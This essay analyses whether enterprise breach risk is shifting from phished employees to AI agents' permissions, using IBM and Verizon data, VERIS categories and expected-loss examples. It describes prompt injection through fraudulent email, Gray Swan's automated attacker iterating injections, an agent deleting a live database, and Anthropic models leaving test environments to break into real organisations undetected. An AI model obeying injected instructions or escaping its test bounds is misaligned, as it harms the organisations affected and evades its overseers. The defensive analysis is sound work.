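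Most attacks on AI systems may not involve misdirecting a model. The two most common causes in IBM's study were compromised plug-ins, applications or APIs (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). An attacker who steals a plug-in's access token can take data without sending the model any text, as the Salesloft Drift attackers did. Narrower permissions for Drift might have limited that theft.

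### Permissions and judgment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, argues that the possible damage from an agent's failure increases directly with the trust and permissions its user has granted. Criminals also charge more for accounts with more permissions. Verizon examined offers from brokers who sell access to companies they have already broken into, and found that an ordinary account typically cost about $700 and an administrator's about $1,300.

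Permissions also limit the harm that a deceived employee can do, but an employee may stop before reaching that limit. A clerk, for example, can refuse a strange request even though the software would allow it. An agent may refuse too, and the best models resist most prompt injections. However, if the model fails and nobody has to approve the action, nothing else prevents the agent from using all its permissions.

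IBM's most quoted finding on this subject is that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. That figure means little without a comparison, because only 40% of all the organisations had any access controls on their AI models and data. Suppose exactly 20% of the 602 organisations, or 120, had an AI-related breach:

| | AI-related breach | All organisations | Rate |
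|---|---|---|---|
| Without access controls | 110 | 361 | 30% |
| With access controls | 10 | 241 | 4% |

On these assumptions, organisations without controls had such breaches about seven times as often. But "proper" controls may be a stricter standard than having any. If only 20% of organisations met it, the rates would be 23% for those without proper controls and 8% for those with them, a much smaller gap. Organisations with good controls probably take other precautions too, so the controls may not explain the whole difference.

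The 92% figure also concerns a failure to control access *to* AI tools, as Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes it, whereas the claim about agent permissions concerns what the tools can reach. A company could let only three trained employees use an agent and still give that agent access to every customer record.

### How a breach report would classify a deceived agent

Verizon's classification scheme, VERIS, sorts harmful actions into seven categories. Social actions exploit people through deception or manipulation. Hacking means bypassing a technical security mechanism to gain access or do harm. Misuse means using entrusted privileges for an unintended purpose, and Error covers anything done incorrectly or inadvertently. The other three are Malware, Physical and Environmental.

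If a clerk believes the fraudulent supplier email, the attack is easy to classify in VERIS as Social, because the attacker has deceived a person. If an agent follows the same email, no category clearly fits. Social doesn't fit, because Verizon's description of the VERIS asset type Person adds "No AI chatbots allowed". Hacking fits poorly because the agent had permission to edit the record. Misuse fits the wording, but all the breaches in Verizon's misuse pattern involved an insider, and neither the manager nor the clerk abused anything. An investigator who blamed the manager for granting too much access might choose Error.

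The categories below are the likeliest readings of Verizon's definitions, not rulings by Verizon.

| Event | Likely category | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk changes bank details after a fraudulent email | Social | Only if an outsider also gets data |
| An agent changes them after the same email | Hacking, Misuse or Error | Only if an outsider also gets data |
| An email makes an agent leak files, as EchoLeak could | Hacking (software flaw) | Yes |
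| Attackers use an agent's stolen tokens, as with Drift | Hacking (stolen credentials) | Yes |
| An agent sends a customer list to the wrong company | Error | Yes |
| An agent deletes a live database | Error | **No** |

Verizon counts an event as a breach only when data has reached an unauthorised party. Data loss was the most common result of the incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, so many of the best-documented agent failures would not appear in Verizon's count of 22,000 breaches. Verizon's figures for first access, which people use to compare phishing with other routes, also leave out breaches caused by Error or Misuse. Cases of deceived agents would therefore be missing from those figures if investigators put them in either category.

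Even if correctly labelled, a hundred breaches through deceived agents would be hard to notice at present, because they would make up less than half a percent of Verizon's total. The steady share of breaches involving a human element is therefore weak evidence against a shift before November 2025, and no evidence about what has happened since.

Changing the categories can also create an apparent trend. This year, Verizon added pretexting, in which an attacker uses a false story in conversation with the victim, to its list of first-access routes. Credential abuse accounted for 13% under the new list, but would have accounted for 16% under the old one. A new category for deceived agents would also take cases from older categories, so Verizon would have to reclassify earlier years before anyone could identify a trend.

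IBM's separate figures for attacks on AI would include a prompt injection that led to a breach, but they also include model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's training data from its answers. Model inversion does not depend on an agent's permissions. IBM studies only organisations that have had a breach, so its "one in five" doesn't measure how often an average company suffers an attack on its AI.

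The recorded cause of a breach can depend on who classifies it. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models left test environments and broke into real organisations. The Record reported that the root cause was a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company helping with the tests, which left the machines open to the internet. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has a machine-written label that lists the cause as a malfunction of the AI systems. A breach investigator could equally record it as a human configuration error.

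To show that risk has moved from user mistakes to agent permissions, incident reports would have to record who or what took the harmful step, whose permissions it used, and whether a person approved it. If a phished employee instructed an agent to take that step, researchers could then count the incident as both a user mistake and a problem with agent permissions.

### Expected loss from phishing and from an agent

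A company can compare the two risks without waiting for better breach reports. The expected loss over a year is

attempts × success rate × loss per success.

All the figures in this example are invented:

| | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1,000 | 0.1% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Agent with similar access | 100 | 0.5% | $200,000 | $100,000 |
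| Agent with wider permissions | 100 | 0.5% | $1,000,000 | **$500,000** |

The phishing success rate in this example is lower than Verizon's click rates because a click alone rarely causes a loss. The agent is five times as easy to deceive, but it costs less than phishing until somebody widens its permissions. The two risks are equal when a successful attack on the agent costs $400,000, twice as much as a successful phishing attack.

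The fivefold increase is much larger than the difference IBM found, which was that prompt injection cost its victims about 18% more than the average breach. If that ratio applied here, the agent's expected loss would be about $118,000, still well below that from phishing. But IBM's average covers whatever AI systems the victims had, including some that may have had few permissions, so it is a poor guide to losses from an agent that can pay suppliers and read the whole customer database.

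In this example, phishing's share of the combined loss falls from two-thirds with the narrower agent to 29% with the wider one, but the company loses $200,000 a year to phishing in both cases. Cutting the phishing budget because that share had fallen would therefore be a mistake.

Expected loss is more useful for choosing between defences. If training prevented one in eight successful phishing attacks, roughly the proportion by which it reduced clicks in the UC San Diego Health trial, it would save $25,000 a year. Returning the agent to its narrower permissions would save $400,000. If the agent already had those narrower permissions, removing more could save at most $100,000, and phishing would deserve more of the company's attention.

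The formula leaves out accidents, which depend on the number of tasks rather than the number of attacks. If an agent performs 20,000 tasks a year and makes a mistake costing $50,000 in 0.01% of them, accidents add $100,000 to the expected annual loss. The company should subtract the cost of mistakes that employees would have made on the same tasks. It should also consider how large a single day's loss could be, because many copies of an agent can fail together even when the expected loss is modest.

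### Reasons to expect a shift

The best argument that risk is moving towards agents is based more on what is likely in the next few years than on recorded breaches. When a company moves a task from a clerk to an agent, attackers can try to manipulate the agent instead of deceiving the clerk. Stronger logins hinder phishing but not prompt injection, so if companies keep improving their logins while giving agents wider permissions, attackers will have good reason to target agents instead.

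This argument depends on agents replacing human access. So far, many agents work alongside employees who keep their accounts, and attackers still succeed without exploiting agents. Software flaws were the first step in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data, almost twice the share for phishing. These flaws are neither user mistakes nor agent permissions, so a company that considers only those two would miss the most common way in.

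Better models could also slow the shift. The most resistant models now block nearly all familiar injections, although they do worse against attackers who practise. In the invented example, cutting the attack success rate from 0.5% to 0.1% would reduce the expected loss from the agent with wider permissions to $100,000. The argument for a shift is therefore strongest for companies that let a weakly protected agent read strangers' messages and take costly actions without approval.

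### Where human mistakes remain

People decide what an agent can access, and they are slow to correct those decisions. Verizon found that half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud systems were still open after almost eight months. Least privilege is hard to apply when a cloud service offers hundreds of separate permissions. Verizon expects attackers to exploit service and machine accounts as agents spread. According to Security Management, only 38% of organisations in IBM's study required IT approval for AI deployments, down from 45% a year earlier.

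Employees also connect tools that nobody has checked. At the average company in Verizon's data, more than 15% of users had installed unauthorised AI browser extensions. These extensions often collect the pages a user visits, including internal ones. Cybersecurity Dive reported that unapproved AI was involved in 43% of security incidents in IBM's study, more than twice the previous year's share. Many of these tools are not agents, but an employee who connects one to a work mailbox is deciding what permissions it gets, often without realising it.

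Users can make mistakes when they approve an agent's actions, as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed. Adding an approval step to limit an agent's permissions therefore brings back the risk of user mistakes, though the step still helps if the requests are rare and clear.

Finally, an attacker who takes over an employee's account can also command any agent that account controls. Attackers used stolen or abused credentials at some stage in 39% of the breaches Verizon studied, three times the share that began with credentials. Some attackers now phone the help desk and pose as an employee who needs a password reset.

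The cost of phishing can therefore rise because of agents. Suppose one in ten phished accounts in the earlier example commands a powerful agent, and that losing such an account costs $1 million instead of $200,000. The average loss per success becomes

0.9 × $200,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $280,000.

With one successful attack a year, the expected loss from phishing rises by 40%, even though employees are no easier to deceive than before. Narrowing the agent's permissions or better protecting the accounts that command it would reduce this loss.

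AI agents may change who makes the most damaging mistakes. A clerk who believes a false invoice can usually misdirect only one payment, while an administrator who gives an agent too much access puts every payment the agent can make at risk. Companies have traditionally given phishing training to all staff, but the smaller group who set agents' permissions and connect their tools need different training.

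### Attackers' own agents

Attackers also use AI agents, and headlines about "AI breaches" often combine this with the risk from a company's own agents. The manufacturer's supplier agent starts with permissions the company gave it, while an attacker's agent has to gain access by exploiting a software flaw, using a stolen password or deceiving someone. Restricting the supplier agent would not stop an attacker's agent from exploiting an unpatched server.

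The three break-ins by Anthropic's models show that agents can get into organisations that gave them no access. According to The Record, the affected organisations had not detected the activity themselves. The models were taking part in tests, but a criminal's agent could be just as hard to notice.

Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps criminals automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. On this view, companies need to keep pace with faster attacks but don't need to reinvent their defences. Verizon adds that this assessment may soon be out of date because AI is changing so quickly.

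The conclusion draws on Anthropic's records of attackers misusing AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed this misuse, and Anthropic shared some of the results with Verizon. The shared results cover 793 attackers whom Anthropic caught misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques. Of the techniques for gaining initial access, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved software flaws. Fewer than 2.5% of all the techniques observed were rare, meaning that at most one known malicious program used them.

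Phishing's share of first access has nevertheless barely changed, so Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against companies. This is limited evidence, because phishing's share can stay constant while the number of attacks grows. AI could also be helping attackers both phish and exploit flaws.

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that breaches in which attackers used AI rose 56% from the previous year. These breaches cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than the overall average. Part of that difference may be due to which organizations were attacked, since 62% of the AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure sectors such as finance and energy. According to SecureWorld, nearly half of the AI-enabled attacks used deepfakes (fake audio or video of a real person). A deepfake of a chief executive demanding an urgent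 payment relies on fooling an employee, so this use of AI makes user mistakes more important.

Attackers' agents can also target a company's agents. In tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker has already attacked coding agents repeatedly until its injections worked. A criminal with a similar program could, at little cost, send the manufacturer's supplier agent a new version of the fraudulent email after each failure. The company would then need to limit both how many messages an unknown sender can send the agent and what the agent may do after reading them.
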